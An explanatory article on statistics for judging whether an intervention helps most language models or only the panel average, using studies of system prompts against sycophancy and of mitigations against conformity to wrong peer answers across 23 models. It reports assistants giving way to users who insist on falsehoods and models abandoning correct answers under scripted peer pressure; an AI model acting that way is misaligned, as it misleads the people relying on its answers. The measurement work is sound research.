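# Does an intervention help most language models or only the average? Measures of consistency across models

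## What is measured when one intervention is tried on many models

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt. When developers dislike something a model does, they can reword its instructions, alter its activations (the internal numbers it computes on the way to an answer) or train it further. Each of these changes is an intervention, which researchers often call a mitigation when the aim is to reduce a fault. They usually test an intervention on several models, known as a model panel, because a method that works on only one model is of limited use to people who run another.

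A common way to summarize the results is to average them over the panel. The average can be above zero because every model improved a little, or because a few improved a great deal and most got worse. Someone about to apply the intervention to a single model would want to know which happened.

### The per-model change

Sycophancy, a familiar fault of chat assistants, means giving way to a user who insists on something false or seeks praise for weak work. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message, can reduce sycophancy in eight widely used assistants. Each assistant went through about 390 conversations with a simulated user who pressed for agreement over five messages, first under an ordinary prompt that describes a warm and witty "AI friend", then under a "factual" prompt that asks for accuracy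 and tells the assistant to hold its position when the user merely insists. Another language model judged the transcripts, and the failure rate is the share of conversations in which it found sycophancy.

| Assistant | Failure rate, ordinary prompt (%) | Failure rate, factual prompt (%) | Per-model change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.4 | 7.4 | +57.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 53.8 | 7.2 | +46.6 |
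| Claude Fable 5.1 | 49.2 | 7.3 | +41.9 |
| GLM 5.3 | 55.1 | 16.2 | +38.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 59.7 | 22.3 | +37.4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 42.3 | 7.4 | +34.9 |
| Grok 4.6 | 26.2 | 0.8 | +25.4 |
| GPT-6-Astra | 27.4 | 3.1 | +24.3 |

The last column shows the per-model change, which is a model's score with the intervention minus its score without it, with the sign set so that positive means better. Fewer failures are better here, so a fall of 57.0 percentage points in the failure rate is shown as +57.0.

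The result of the subtraction depends on which prompt counts as "without" the intervention. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative. The ordinary prompt in this test is about 2,000 words long and asks the assistant to make the user feel heard. The factual instructions might have had less to correct if the comparison had been with a blank prompt or a less warm one.

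The ranking of the models also depends on whether improvement is measured in percentage points or as a proportion of initial failures, although whether a given model improved does not. Grok 4.6 has one of the smallest point changes in the table, but its failure rate started at 26.2%, so it could not have improved by more than 26.2 points. Its failures fell by 97%. Kimi K3 improved by twelve points more, but its failures fell by only 63%.

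Finally, a measured change applies only to the outcome that was measured. Pulipaka and colleagues also ran 110 conversations that tested whether the assistant acknowledged what the user had disclosed about their feelings or circumstances. The factual prompt lowered all eight assistants' scores on this test, by 14 points on average.

### The pooled average and its weights

The pooled average is the mean of the per-model changes, (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) / n, where dᵢ is the change in model i and n is the number of models in the panel. For the eight assistants in the table, it is +38.3 points.

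This formula gives every model equal weight, however many questions it answered. The alternative is to pool the answers from all the models and give each answer equal weight. In the flattery test the choice makes no visible difference, because seven assistants have 390 scored conversations and the eighth has 386. It matters when the number of usable questions depends on the model. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) measured how often a model keeps a correct answer after other models contradict it, so they could test each model only on questions it had already answered correctly alone. Accurate models therefore faced more questions, and pooling would have given them more weight. Hussain and Nielbo weighted their 23 models equally.

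Weighting by model and weighting by question can give averages with opposite signs, even on the same data. Suppose an accurate model has 900 eligible questions and gains 2 points, while a weaker model has 300 and loses 4. Weighted by model, the average change is (2 − 4) / 2 = −1 point. Weighted by question, it is (900 × 2 − 300 × 4) / 1,200 = +0.5 points. Both averages are valid, but the first describes a model picked at random from the panel, and the second describes an answer picked at random from all the models' answers. Equal weighting is the natural choice for a question about how many models an intervention helps, because that question counts models. A company that sends nine tenths of its traffic to one model might reasonably prefer its own weights.

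### Two panels with the same average

A simple identity connects the pooled average to the models that gained and the models that lost:

pooled average = (share improved × mean gain) − (share worsened × mean loss)

The mean gain is the average improvement among the models that improved, and the mean loss is the average decline among those that worsened, written as a positive number. The sum of the changes across all models is the number that improved times the mean gain, minus the number that worsened times the mean loss, because unchanged models add zero. Dividing by the number of models in the panel shows that the average change equals the share that improved times the mean gain, minus the share that worsened times the mean loss.

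Suppose an intervention is tried on two panels of ten models each. In panel A, every model gains 1.2 points. In panel B, four models gain 6 points and six lose 2.

| Panel | Share improved × mean gain | Share worsened × mean loss | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 × 1.2 = 1.2 | 0 | +1.2 |
| B | 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 | 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 | +1.2 |

Panel B contains offsetting effects, which are gains in some models and losses in others that partly cancel in the average. Its median change is −2, so a model picked at random is more likely to be harmed than helped. The average doesn't show this, and it can stay positive even when most models get worse. If seven of the ten models lost 2 points and three gained 6, the average would still be +0.4. If nine lost 2 points and one gained 30, it would be +1.2, the same as Panel B's. In a real panel, one method that Hussain and Nielbo tested raised the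 average by 1.4 points on a general-knowledge benchmark but made 14 of the 23 models worse.

Testing each model on more questions does not show whether an intervention helps most models if only the average effect is reported. *Individualized prescriptive inference in ischaemic stroke* points out that when two equal-sized groups of patients respond in opposite ways, the average effect tends towards zero, no matter how large the study is, how good its data are or how strong the effect is in each group.

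The identity is simpler when each individual's outcome is a yes or no, such as whether a jobseeker finds work. For such outcomes, *What's the Harm?* (2022) sorts individuals into those who benefit from a change, those it doesn't affect and those it harms, with individual effects of +1, 0 and −1. The average effect is then the share who benefit minus the share harmed. Benchmark scores also show the size of each gain or loss. Because these sizes can differ, four models' gains can outweigh six models' losses.

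### Sampling error and heterogeneity

The ten-model example used exact figures, but measured changes are never exact. A test includes only some of the possible questions, and a model may answer the same question differently on a second run. The resulting variation is called sampling error. Just as a fair coin can land heads 54 times in 100 flips, a model can score 2 points lower under a new prompt that has no effect on its true performance.

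Pulipaka and colleagues measured part of this variation directly. They ran 200 scenarios three times each with three of the assistants and compared the verdicts. Two runs of the same scenario disagreed on pass or fail about a quarter of the time. The reversals went in both directions and largely cancelled, so an assistant's sycophancy rate over 100 conversations changed by only 3 to 5 points between runs. For the full set of 390, they expected the rate to vary typically by about 2 points. Gains of 24 to 57 points are far larger than that, but a gain of 1.2 points would be smaller. If each score in panel A had an error of 2 points, about three of its ten models would appear to have got worse even if the intervention had helped all ten.

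Heterogeneity is the real variation between models in an intervention's effect, the part that would remain even with unlimited questions and runs. Effects can differ in size but not direction. For example, the flattery prompt helped both Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6-Astra, but it helped Gemini more than twice as much, a gap too wide for rerun noise to explain. Heterogeneity produces offsetting effects only when it is large enough, relative to the average effect, that the effect on some models is negative.

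It can be hard to tell a real change in a single model from chance. On the 110 conversations about acknowledging what the user had shared, GLM 5.3 failed 6 times under the ordinary prompt and 9 times under the factual one. Kimi K3 failed 5 times and then 10. Both appeared to get worse, but by only a few conversations each. The judge also scored the flattery conversations for the same fault, which brought the total to 500 per assistant. On this larger set, GLM 5.3's failure rate still rose, from 3.8% to 8.4%, but Kimi K3's barely changed, from 5.2% to 5.4%. The added conversations had a different purpose, so the larger test is not just a bigger sample of the same kind of conversation, but its results are still a reason to be cautious about small negative changes.

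### Why models are easier to test than patients

Medicine has dealt with this problem for much longer, but its researchers cannot directly measure a treatment's effect on one person. Holland defined the effect of a treatment on one unit, such as a person or a plot of land, as the difference between its response under the treatment and its response under the alternative. Nobody can observe both responses, which Holland called the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. He gave the example of a fourth-grader who takes either a new year-long arithmetic course or the standard one, and cannot go back and take the other. Researchers therefore compare groups of people and estimate the average effect.

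That leaves much unknown, even in a well-run randomized trial. Let p₁ be the proportion of patients who recover with a drug and p₀ the proportion who recover without it. Ciocănea-Teodorescu, Gabriel and Sjölander (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials*, explain that the share of patients who recover only because of the drug is at least the larger of 0 and p₁ − p₀ and at most the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀. If half the patients recover in each group, the average effect is zero, but the drug may have changed nobody's outcome, or it may have caused half of all patients to recover and prevented the other half from recovering. Adding more patients of the same kind does not narrow this range, though further facts about the patients can.

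It is sometimes possible to learn a unit's response to both conditions by putting it through them in turn. Holland's example is a light switch. Anyone who flicks it on and off feels sure of knowing both responses, but that confidence rests on two assumptions. The response to the first condition must not depend on when it is measured, and going through the first condition must not affect the response to the second. Patients seldom meet these assumptions, because their illnesses progress, the seasons change and drugs linger in the body. A trial can give each patient both treatments several times, and according to *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials*, this repetition separates a patient's particular response to a treatment from other sources of variation. In *The Precision HYpertenSIon Care (PHYSIC) study*, each patient takes four blood-pressure drugs in turn and then repeats two,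 because a good period on one drug might otherwise reflect the time of year. *Response heterogeneity* describes such designs as rare in practice because they are long, expensive and sometimes unethical.

Testing the same subject with and without an intervention is routine when the subject is a language model. A fixed copy of a model starts each test conversation with no trace of the previous one, so a tester can run both conditions in either order, as often as the budget allows. *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models* (2025), which used a GPT model to simulate respondents to an economic survey, lists the ability to observe the same simulated subject under any treatment among the biggest advantages of working with such models.

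The advantage has limits. Holland remarked that the switch experiment would be undermined if the light had already been flickering for no apparent reason, and a language model's answers also vary between identical runs. Running a model once with the intervention and once without it gives a noisy estimate of the effect, and a good estimate requires repetition over many questions. A model that a company serves over the internet may also change between the two runs. Even so, a tester can estimate the effect on each model separately, whereas a medical trial usually yields only the effect on a group.

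Researchers who have a separate estimate for every model still disagree about what to report. Some favour the pooled average as the best single figure for what the intervention does across the panel. Others want the number of models helped and harmed, including the worse count (the number whose change is negative), perhaps with a sign test of whether the split differs from what a fair coin would give. Statisticians who combine the results of many studies tend to prefer the spread of the true effects, with sampling error removed, because it indicates what to expect from a model outside the panel. A fourth group considers each model a separate experiment and thinks a report should give every model's result with its margin of error.

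## Mitigations of peer pressure tested on 23 models

When several language models work on a problem together, each can usually read the others' answers before giving its own. This can help the group correct one member's mistake, but a wrong majority can also lead a model to abandon a correct answer. Researchers call this conformity, a term from psychology. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes students who had to say which of three lines matched a fourth. They erred less than 1% of the time when alone, but went along with a wrong answer in 36.8% of cases when the experimenter had told the rest of the group to give it.

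Hussain and Nielbo put 23 models in a similar situation and tested six ways to get them to keep their correct answers. For five of the six, they reported both the average change and the number of models that got worse.

### How the study measured peer pressure

All 23 models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. They come from 19 families, date from 2023 to 2026 and have between 14 and 70 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. Each model answered questions from three datasets. MMLU has 14,042 multiple-choice questions across 57 subjects, GPQA has 427 much harder multiple-choice science questions, and SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions without answer options.

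Each model first answered every question alone. It then saw the questions again, with a note listing what other AI assistants had supposedly answered. These assistants didn't exist, and Hussain and Nielbo had scripted their replies. On questions the model had answered correctly alone, four peers typically agreed on the same wrong answer. On questions it had got wrong, they agreed on the right one. This gives two scores:

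Resistance = correct answers the model keeps against wrong peers / all its correct answers given alone

Receptivity = wrong answers the model corrects after seeing right peers / all its wrong answers given alone

If a model answers 300 questions correctly on its own and keeps 240 of those answers under peer pressure, its Resistance is 80%. If it keeps 246 with a mitigation, its Resistance is 82% and its per-model change is +2 points. The conformity rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model replaces with the peers' wrong answer. Resistance and conformity add up to slightly less than 100% because a model sometimes gives a third answer or none.

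Without any mitigation, four wrong peers reversed 22.8% of correct answers on MMLU, 54.8% on GPQA and 71.0% on SimpleQA, averaged over the models. On MMLU, Yi-1.5-34B-Chat adopted the peers' answer in 1.8% of cases, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite-Chat did so in 83.7%. Four models abandoned more than half of their correct answers, and nine abandoned fewer than a tenth.

Some of those correct answers were lucky guesses, since a model guessing at random among four options is right a quarter of the time. Hussain and Nielbo estimate that guesses made up roughly 12% of the correct answers on MMLU and as many as 57% on GPQA. Resistance on GPQA is therefore partly a measure of whether a model sticks to a guess.

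The full experiment had 19 conditions. In one, the model answered alone. Five varied the pressure from wrong peers, and one presented four correct peers. The other twelve tested each of the six mitigations once with wrong peers and once with correct ones. Across all models and datasets, the experiment produced more than a million graded answers.

### Five mitigations that require an immediate answer

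Five of the six mitigations don't let the model reason through the question before answering. On multiple-choice questions, the software restricted the output to one of the four letters. The exception was gpt-oss-20b, which always writes some reasoning first.

Devil's Advocate changes what the peers say, so that three agree on a wrong answer and the fourth gives a different wrong answer. The other four mitigations leave the peers unanimous and add an instruction. Question Distillation tells the model to focus on the question and the facts and ignore how the other assistants framed their answers. Empowered Persona describes the model as a confident, independent expert who should not defer to others just because they agree. Reflection asks it to "reconsider the question carefully on its own merits" before answering. Anchored Reconsideration, which Hussain and Nielbo wrote themselves, lets the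 model change its answer only if it can identify a specific reason the others are right.

The sixth mitigation, Reasoning-first, asks the model to work through the question step by step. This produces long answers, which are expensive to generate, so Hussain and Nielbo ran it on samples of 300 questions for MMLU and SimpleQA. They left it out of their table of consistency across models.

Four of the mitigations come from earlier studies with far fewer models. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed Devil's Advocate and Question Distillation and tested them on models from four families. *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (Weng, Chen and Wang, 2025) proposed Empowered Persona and Reflection and tested them on two models.

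That two-model test already showed opposite effects on the two models. In one set-up, the peers answered correctly for several rounds and then agreed on a wrong answer in the last. Asking the model to double-check its answer cut Llama3-70B's conformity rate from 44.4% to 22.8%, but raised Qwen2-72B's from 30.5% to 45.0%. On average, the rate fell by 3.55 points, although one model improved by far more than that and the other got worse. Two models are also too few to show which one is the exception.

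Hussain and Nielbo's versions of the mitigations differ from the originals in ways that could affect the results. Zhu and colleagues added a dissenter to an existing majority, whereas Hussain and Nielbo replaced one of four agreeing peers with a dissenter, which also reduced the majority to three. The original Question Distillation condensed the peers' answers into a single sentence, but the new version keeps the full list and adds an instruction. Weng and colleagues asked the model to review its answer, while the new version of Reflection comes before the model's only answer. A poor result on the 23 models therefore doesn't directly show that the original method is ineffective.

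### Average changes and worse counts

The table gives the mean change in Resistance, in percentage points, and the worse count out of 23 for each dataset.

| Mitigation | Mean change: MMLU | Mean change: GPQA | Mean change: SimpleQA | Worse: MMLU | Worse: GPQA | Worse: SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.4 | −0.8 | +1.2 | 14 | 12 | 7 |
| Question Distillation | +5.0 | +3.9 | +1.8 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
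| Empowered Persona | +4.6 | +8.0 | +5.5 | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Reflection | +7.2 | +8.3 | +9.8 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | +4.6 | +5.5 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Reflection has the largest average gain on every dataset and harms the fewest models. Among the other methods, the average gain is a poor predictor of how many models are harmed. On MMLU, the average gains for Question Distillation, Anchored Reconsideration and Empowered Persona are within 0.4 points of each other, but the methods make four, six and eight models worse, respectively. On GPQA, Empowered Persona has almost the same average gain as Reflection but makes five models worse, compared with two for Reflection.

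These figures use the full question pools, which contain every question that a model had answered correctly alone. Hussain and Nielbo also calculated averages on a smaller matched set, the questions they had drawn for the reasoning samples, and their published confidence intervals for the mitigations are for that set. The two sets usually give similar averages. Reflection's gain on MMLU is 7.2 points on the full pools and 7.9 on the matched set. The largest relative gap is for Devil's Advocate on SimpleQA, which gains 1.2 points on the full pools and 0.1 on the matched set. Few models answer many SimpleQA questions correctly, so its matched set contains only 598 initially correct answers, or about 26 per model.

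The paper's discussion of Devil's Advocate on MMLU makes the two sets easy to confuse, because it puts an interval from the matched questions next to the count of 14 from the full pools. The average is +1.5 on the matched questions and +1.4 on the full pools. The difference is small here, but on SimpleQA the same pairing would put a worse count of 7 next to an average close to zero.

### How 14 models can get worse while the average rises

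Devil's Advocate raised average Resistance on MMLU by 1.4 points across the 23 models, a net total of 23 × 1.4 = 32.2 points. Resistance fell in 14 models, so the combined gains of the other nine exceeded the combined losses of those 14 by 32.2 points.

Suppose that the 14 models lost 2 points each, or 28 points in total. The remaining nine then had to gain 32.2 + 28 = 60.2 points between them, which is about 6.7 each. The paper does not give each model's change under the mitigations, so the 2 points are an assumption. Other assumptions give other answers:

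| Mean loss among the 14 models (points) | Mean gain needed among the other nine (points) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 6.7 |
| 4 | 9.8 |

Even if the 14 losses were close to zero, the other nine models would have to gain 3.6 points on average, more than twice the pooled average. If Devil's Advocate left any of the nine unchanged, the rest must have gained more.

The nine models that gave up fewer than a tenth of their correct answers had little room for gains of this size. Yi-1.5-34B-Chat, for example, could gain only a few points of Resistance. The large gains therefore probably came from models that already conformed often. If so, the average of +1.4 mostly reflects the effect of Devil's Advocate on easily swayed models, and someone who runs a model that conforms less often would learn little from it.

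The same calculation gives a very different result for Reflection, whose changes on MMLU add up to 165.6 points, with only two models getting worse. If those two lost 2 points each, the other 21 gained about 8.1 points on average, close to the pooled figure of 7.2.

Hussain and Nielbo write that Devil's Advocate "improves and degrades Resistance at almost equal rates". That fits GPQA, where 12 models got worse and at most 11 improved. It fits MMLU only loosely, since 14 models got worse and 9 improved, and it does not fit SimpleQA, where only 7 got worse and at most 16 improved. Across the three datasets, 33 of 69 comparisons were declines, which is close to half, but that total combines MMLU, where most models got worse, with SimpleQA, where most improved.

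The SimpleQA results also show that similar average gains can come with different numbers of harmed models. Devil's Advocate raised the average by 1.2 points on SimpleQA and 1.4 on MMLU, but it harmed half as many models on SimpleQA. If the seven models that got worse on SimpleQA lost 2 points each, the other 16 needed to gain an average of only 2.6 points to produce the overall gain. Fewer models may have been harmed partly because models kept just 20% of their correct SimpleQA answers without the mitigation, which left most of them plenty of room to improve.

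### Why a second wrong answer might not help

Hussain and Nielbo attribute the weak result to what the dissenter says. They point to another condition with the same three-to-one split, in which the lone dissenter gives the correct answer. Compared with four unanimous wrong peers, this lowered conformity by 7.5 points on MMLU, 8.8 on GPQA and 16.0 on SimpleQA. Every model conformed less on SimpleQA, and the only exceptions elsewhere were one model on GPQA and two on MMLU. Both conditions break the group's unanimity, so breaking it cannot explain why one works so much better than the other.

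The comparison supports the paper's conclusion that a correct dissenter is more useful than a wrong one. It is less useful for reducing conformity in practice, because arranging for a correct dissenter requires already knowing the answer. The scoring may also have counted against Devil's Advocate, which could weaken the majority's influence and still lower Resistance. If a model follows the dissenter instead of the majority, its Resistance falls because it has still given up its correct answer.

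This explanation suggests why a wrong dissenter might do little good on average, but not why some models gained several points while 14 did worse, since the dissenter was equally wrong for all 23. Zhu and colleagues found a milder division. The benefit was clear in Gemma 2 and Llama 3, which conformed readily, and smaller in Mistral and Qwen2, which conformed less to begin with.

People seem to benefit more from a wrong dissenter, at least on visual questions. When Asch added a dissenter whose answer was further from the truth than the majority's, errors fell to 9%. A later experiment with female undergraduates, *Extreme dissent, conformity reduction and the bases of social influence*, found that such a dissenter significantly reduced conformity on visual questions but not on matters of opinion. A dissenter who gave the correct or popular answer reduced conformity on both.

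A correct dissenter does not help models in every set-up. In one of Weng and colleagues' tests, replacing one of six wrong peers with a correct one raised Qwen2-72B's conformity from 30.0% to 39.9%. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) assigned 12 open-weight models and their peers to groups, such as "Group Blue" and "Group Green". When a wrong majority belonged to the model's own group, conformity was 16.7% with no dissenter, 16.4% with a correct dissenter from that group, and 21.4% with a correct dissenter from the other group. The near-unanimous benefit that Hussain and Nielbo found may depend on their describing the models' peers simply as other AI assistants.

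### Confident peers and peers who give a reason

The study also has a second pair of effects, one widely shared across models and one divided. In two of the pressure conditions, all four peers agreed on the wrong answer. In one they said they were absolutely certain, and in the other they added only a one-line rationale, that the answer fitted the standard interpretation. Neither condition is a mitigation, so the table shows the change in conformity compared with a plain assertion of the same answer. A minus sign means that fewer correct answers were lost to the peers.

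| Change in the peers' wording | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty: mean change in conformity (points) | −4.2 | −6.6 | −12.7 |
| Certainty: models in which conformity fell | 21 of 23 | 21 of 23 | 23 of 23 |
| Rationale: mean change in conformity (points) | +2.1 | +0.1 | +3.2 |
| Rationale: models in which conformity rose | 14 of 23 | 12 of 23 | 16 of 23 |

Certainty made the peers less persuasive for nearly every model. The rationale made them more persuasive on average, and Hussain and Nielbo infer in their main text that models treat a stated reason as evidence. But on MMLU, conformity did not rise in nine of the 23 models. On GPQA, it rose in about half of them, and average conformity barely changed. Hussain and Nielbo acknowledge in the appendix that the effect of the rationale is not shared by all the models.

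An effect can appear in almost every model in one study and still reverse in another. Zhu and colleagues also compared confident peers with peers who stated their answers in a neutral, conversational way, and found that confidence consistently *increased* conformity. Their results might differ because their confident peers used phrases such as "Kings, of course", or because their models were older and smaller. Agreement among 21 or 23 models is good evidence about the effect of the sentence used in all their prompts, but it doesn't show that another way of expressing certainty would have the same effect.

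### Limits of the study

The mitigations have the same problem, because Hussain and Nielbo tested each with only one wording. A different wording of the Empowered Persona instruction might have produced a different average or harmed different models. Weng and colleagues tried three persona prompts and warned that it would be hard to write one that suits every model, since some models are too trusting and others too suspicious.

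All the models ran at temperature 0, which means they chose the most probable next word every time. This removes most of the variation between runs, but the results may not hold under the random sampling that chat assistants normally use. The study also fixed the peers' replies in advance and limited each exchange to one round, so it does not cover models that argue back and forth.

The tests also lacked a placebo, such as a neutral sentence added in place of a mitigation or a peer's answer. Hu and Qu (2026) ran such controls on six open-weight models in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. When asked only to double-check, the models abandoned 10.3% of their correct answers. Six lines of neutral reminders that suggested no answer raised this to 19.7%. If neutral text can change answers that much, a change of 1 or 2 points under a mitigation might have little to do with the instruction's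 content.

Hu and Qu also repeated a wrong answer six times without attributing it to anyone, and the models abandoned 66.5% of their correct answers. They abandoned fewer, 57.4%, when the same lines were attributed to numbered people. Hussain and Nielbo point out that when their models abandoned an answer, they switched to the one the peers had named 84% to 89% of the time, which rules out random drift as the main cause. But the models may have been copying whatever answer the prompt repeated rather than deferring to peers. The measured changes in Resistance hold either way, but the mitigations may be correcting something other than social pressure.

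The consistency table also covers only one of the two scores. The methods that raised Resistance generally lowered Receptivity. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) found the same trade-off in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* when they added a reflection step to four models.

Finally, the count of models that got worse includes any decline, so a fall of a tenth of a point counts as much as a fall of ten points. The average model answered about 158 GPQA questions correctly alone, so giving up one more of those answers under peer pressure lowers its Resistance by roughly 0.6 points, enough to count it as harmed. On MMLU, models answered far more questions correctly alone, so a much smaller decline would be enough.

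## The case for reporting the pooled average

A count of the models that got worse ignores the size of each change. On GPQA, the set of hard science questions, Question Distillation made four of the 23 models worse and Empowered Persona made five worse, but Empowered Persona raised Resistance by 8.0 points on average, compared with 3.9 for Question Distillation.

Averaging also cancels some of the noise in individual results. In panel A, an error of 2 points in each score made about three of the ten models appear to get worse. Each model's change is the difference between two scores, so its error is 2 × √2, or about 2.8 points. If the errors are independent, the average of the ten changes has an error of 2.8 / √10, or about 0.9 points, so it is usually within about a point of the true gain of 1.2.

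Averaging across models doesn't cancel all noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, the variation between repeated answers, from data noise, the variation from the choice of questions. Averaging reduces prediction noise because it is separate for each model, but data noise is partly shared because the models usually answer the same questions. If a test happens to contain many questions on which the intervention works well, every model's measured change will be too high, and adding models won't correct it. When Wang compared pairs of models on the same questions, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. Hussain and Nielbo had already removed most prediction noise by running their models at temperature 0, so averaging probably cancels less of the noise that remains.

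The third argument is that the panel's average estimates the expected effect on a model outside the panel, provided the panel resembles a random sample from a population that includes that model. This condition is hard to meet. The average for the 23 mid-sized open-weight models, for example, is weak evidence about the much larger models that companies serve over the internet.

### How the cluster bootstrap works

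A different panel would have given a different average, so the average needs a margin of error. Hussain and Nielbo calculated theirs with a cluster bootstrap, which uses the variation within one panel to estimate how much the average would vary between panels. It has five steps:

1. Calculate the per-model change for each of the 23 models.
2. Draw 23 models at random from the panel, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some models come up two or three times, and about eight typically don't come up at all.
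3. Average the changes of the models drawn, counting a model twice if it came up twice.
4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times.
5. Sort the 10,000 averages and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The range that remains is the 95% interval.

Suppose a panel has five models, A to E, with changes of +8, +3, −1, −1 and −2. Their average is +1.4. Three draws might look like this:

| Models drawn | Average change |
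|---|---|
| A, A, C, D, E | (8 + 8 − 1 − 1 − 2) / 5 = +2.4 |
| B, C, C, D, E | (3 − 1 − 1 − 1 − 2) / 5 = −0.4 |
| A, B, B, C, E | (8 + 3 + 3 − 1 − 2) / 5 = +2.2 |

The result depends heavily on how often model A comes up. An average that relies on one model therefore gets a wide interval.

The procedure resamples whole models because thousands of answers from one model are not independent evidence about models in general. The general rule, given in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (2014), is to resample in the same way the data were drawn. Other studies resample the questions instead. *MisleadQA* (2026) averages over six models with equal weight, but keeps the same six in every draw and resamples 489 groups of related questions. Its intervals indicate how the result might change with other questions, whereas Hussain and Nielbo's indicate how it might change with other models.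 *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), which also resamples questions, warns that its intervals do not cover a different sample of models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) resamples whole models, as Hussain and Nielbo do, because it tests whether one method of grading text is reliably better across a group of models.

### What the intervals cover

The table gives the intervals for MMLU. The averages and intervals come from the matched questions, and the worse counts from the full pools.

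| Mitigation | Average change in Resistance | 95% interval | Models that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | +1.5 | −1.7 to +5.4 | 14 of 23 |
| Question Distillation | +5.1 | +2.5 to +8.4 | 4 of 23 |
| Empowered Persona | +4.5 | +1.3 to +8.3 | 8 of 23 |
| Reflection | +7.9 | +4.5 to +11.6 | 2 of 23 |
| Anchored Reconsideration | +4.9 | +1.5 to +8.5 | 6 of 23 |

The interval for Devil's Advocate includes zero, so the data are compatible with a small average loss, no average effect or a moderate average gain. The method may still affect individual models, because opposite effects can cancel in the average. *DEPART* (2026) tested seven models in 54 languages to see whether they do worse in languages whose words they must split into more pieces. The strength of this relationship varied between models, and opposing effects pulled the pooled estimate towards zero.

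Empowered Persona's interval of +1.3 to +8.3 excludes zero, although eight models got worse. Those eight models are all below the interval, which is possible because it is a range for the mean, not for individual models' results.

The interval around an average can exclude zero even when most models get worse. Suppose 14 of 23 models lose 1 point each and the other 9 gain 12 points each. The average is (9 × 12 − 14 × 1) / 23 = +4.1, and the cluster bootstrap would give an interval of roughly +1 to +7. Those figures alone would support the conclusion that the intervention works on average, but not that it helps most models. Testing four times as many models of the same kind would halve the width of the interval, but the share harmed would stay at about 61%. A prediction interval, which describes the effect on a single new model, would narrow much less.

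The intervals are also somewhat too narrow for a panel of this size. According to *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, the percentile method in step 5 underestimates uncertainty in small samples, even when the data are normally distributed. Its formulas give a correction of about 8% for 23 models, which would widen Empowered Persona's interval to roughly +1.0 to +8.6. With five models, the interval would need to be more than 50% wider.

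Skewed data, such as a few large gains among many small losses, make the problem worse. In simulations with a strongly skewed population, percentile intervals did not extend far enough on the long side, and they needed a sample of about 2,400 before the error rate on each side came within 10% of its intended value. The bootstrap t, which divides each redrawn average's deviation by that draw's standard error, needed about 100. Few panels of language models include even 100 models, and none is close to 2,400.

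*GYROval* (2026) estimates that tests designed to have a 5% false positive rate have a rate of 8% to 12% with panels of 11 to 20 models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises treating results from fewer than about five independent models as descriptive and not generalizing beyond the models tested.

### Leaving models out

Recalculating an average without each model in turn shows whether it depends on one influential model. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, did this for a comparison of eight models that had to work out what speakers meant in English and Chinese. Models developed mainly in a Chinese-language context did relatively better in Chinese than those developed mainly in English. The difference was +0.501 on a log-odds scale, where zero means no difference. With one model removed, it ranged from +0.384 (without Llama-3.2-3B)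 to +0.608 (without Llama-3.3-70B) and remained statistically significant every time, so no single model was responsible for it.

Cao and colleagues also tested an intervention that prompted the same eight models to reason step by step before answering. They published each model's accuracy with and without the prompt, so readers can calculate the change for each model and apply the same check.

| Model | Change in English (points) | Change in Chinese (points) |
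|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +1.66 | −2.57 |
| Qwen3-32B | +2.52 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.95 | −3.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | −1.23 | −2.30 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | −0.13 | −0.65 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.63 | +3.15 |
| Llama-3-8B | +4.87 | +5.28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −1.30 | +2.07 |
| **Average** | **+0.76** | **+0.29** |

In English, the average stays positive whichever model is left out, ranging from +0.17 to +1.05, even though four of the eight models got worse. In Chinese, leaving out Llama-3-8B lowers the average from +0.29 to −0.43, so the small gain depends on that one model. Neither average is clearly different from zero with so few models, and the smallest changes may be noise.

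Removing one model at a time can fail to show that an average depends on two or three. The English result becomes slightly negative when Llama-3-8B and either Qwen3-32B or DeepSeek-V4-Flash are removed. Hussain and Nielbo therefore removed every possible set of one, two or three models from their panel of 23, which gives 23, 253 and 1,771 sets respectively.

Hussain and Nielbo checked whether a few weak models might explain the shortfall of Reasoning-first, the mitigation that prompts models to work step by step. Its Resistance was 0.6 points lower on GPQA and 1.9 points lower on SimpleQA than the other methods' trade-off would predict at the same level of Receptivity. Excluding one or two models never made both differences positive. Only three of the 1,771 exclusions of three models did, and the most favourable produced differences of just +0.3 and +0.4, with intervals that included zero.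 Removing OLMo-2-0325-32B-Instruct, which did not produce the requested reasoning, changed the differences by less than 0.2 points.

They did not publish the same check for the average gains of the other five mitigations, but the totals give some idea of how those averages would hold up. The changes under Devil's Advocate on MMLU add up to about 32 points, so three models that each gained 11 could account for the whole positive average. Under Empowered Persona the total is about 106, so three models would each need to have gained more than 35 points to do the same.

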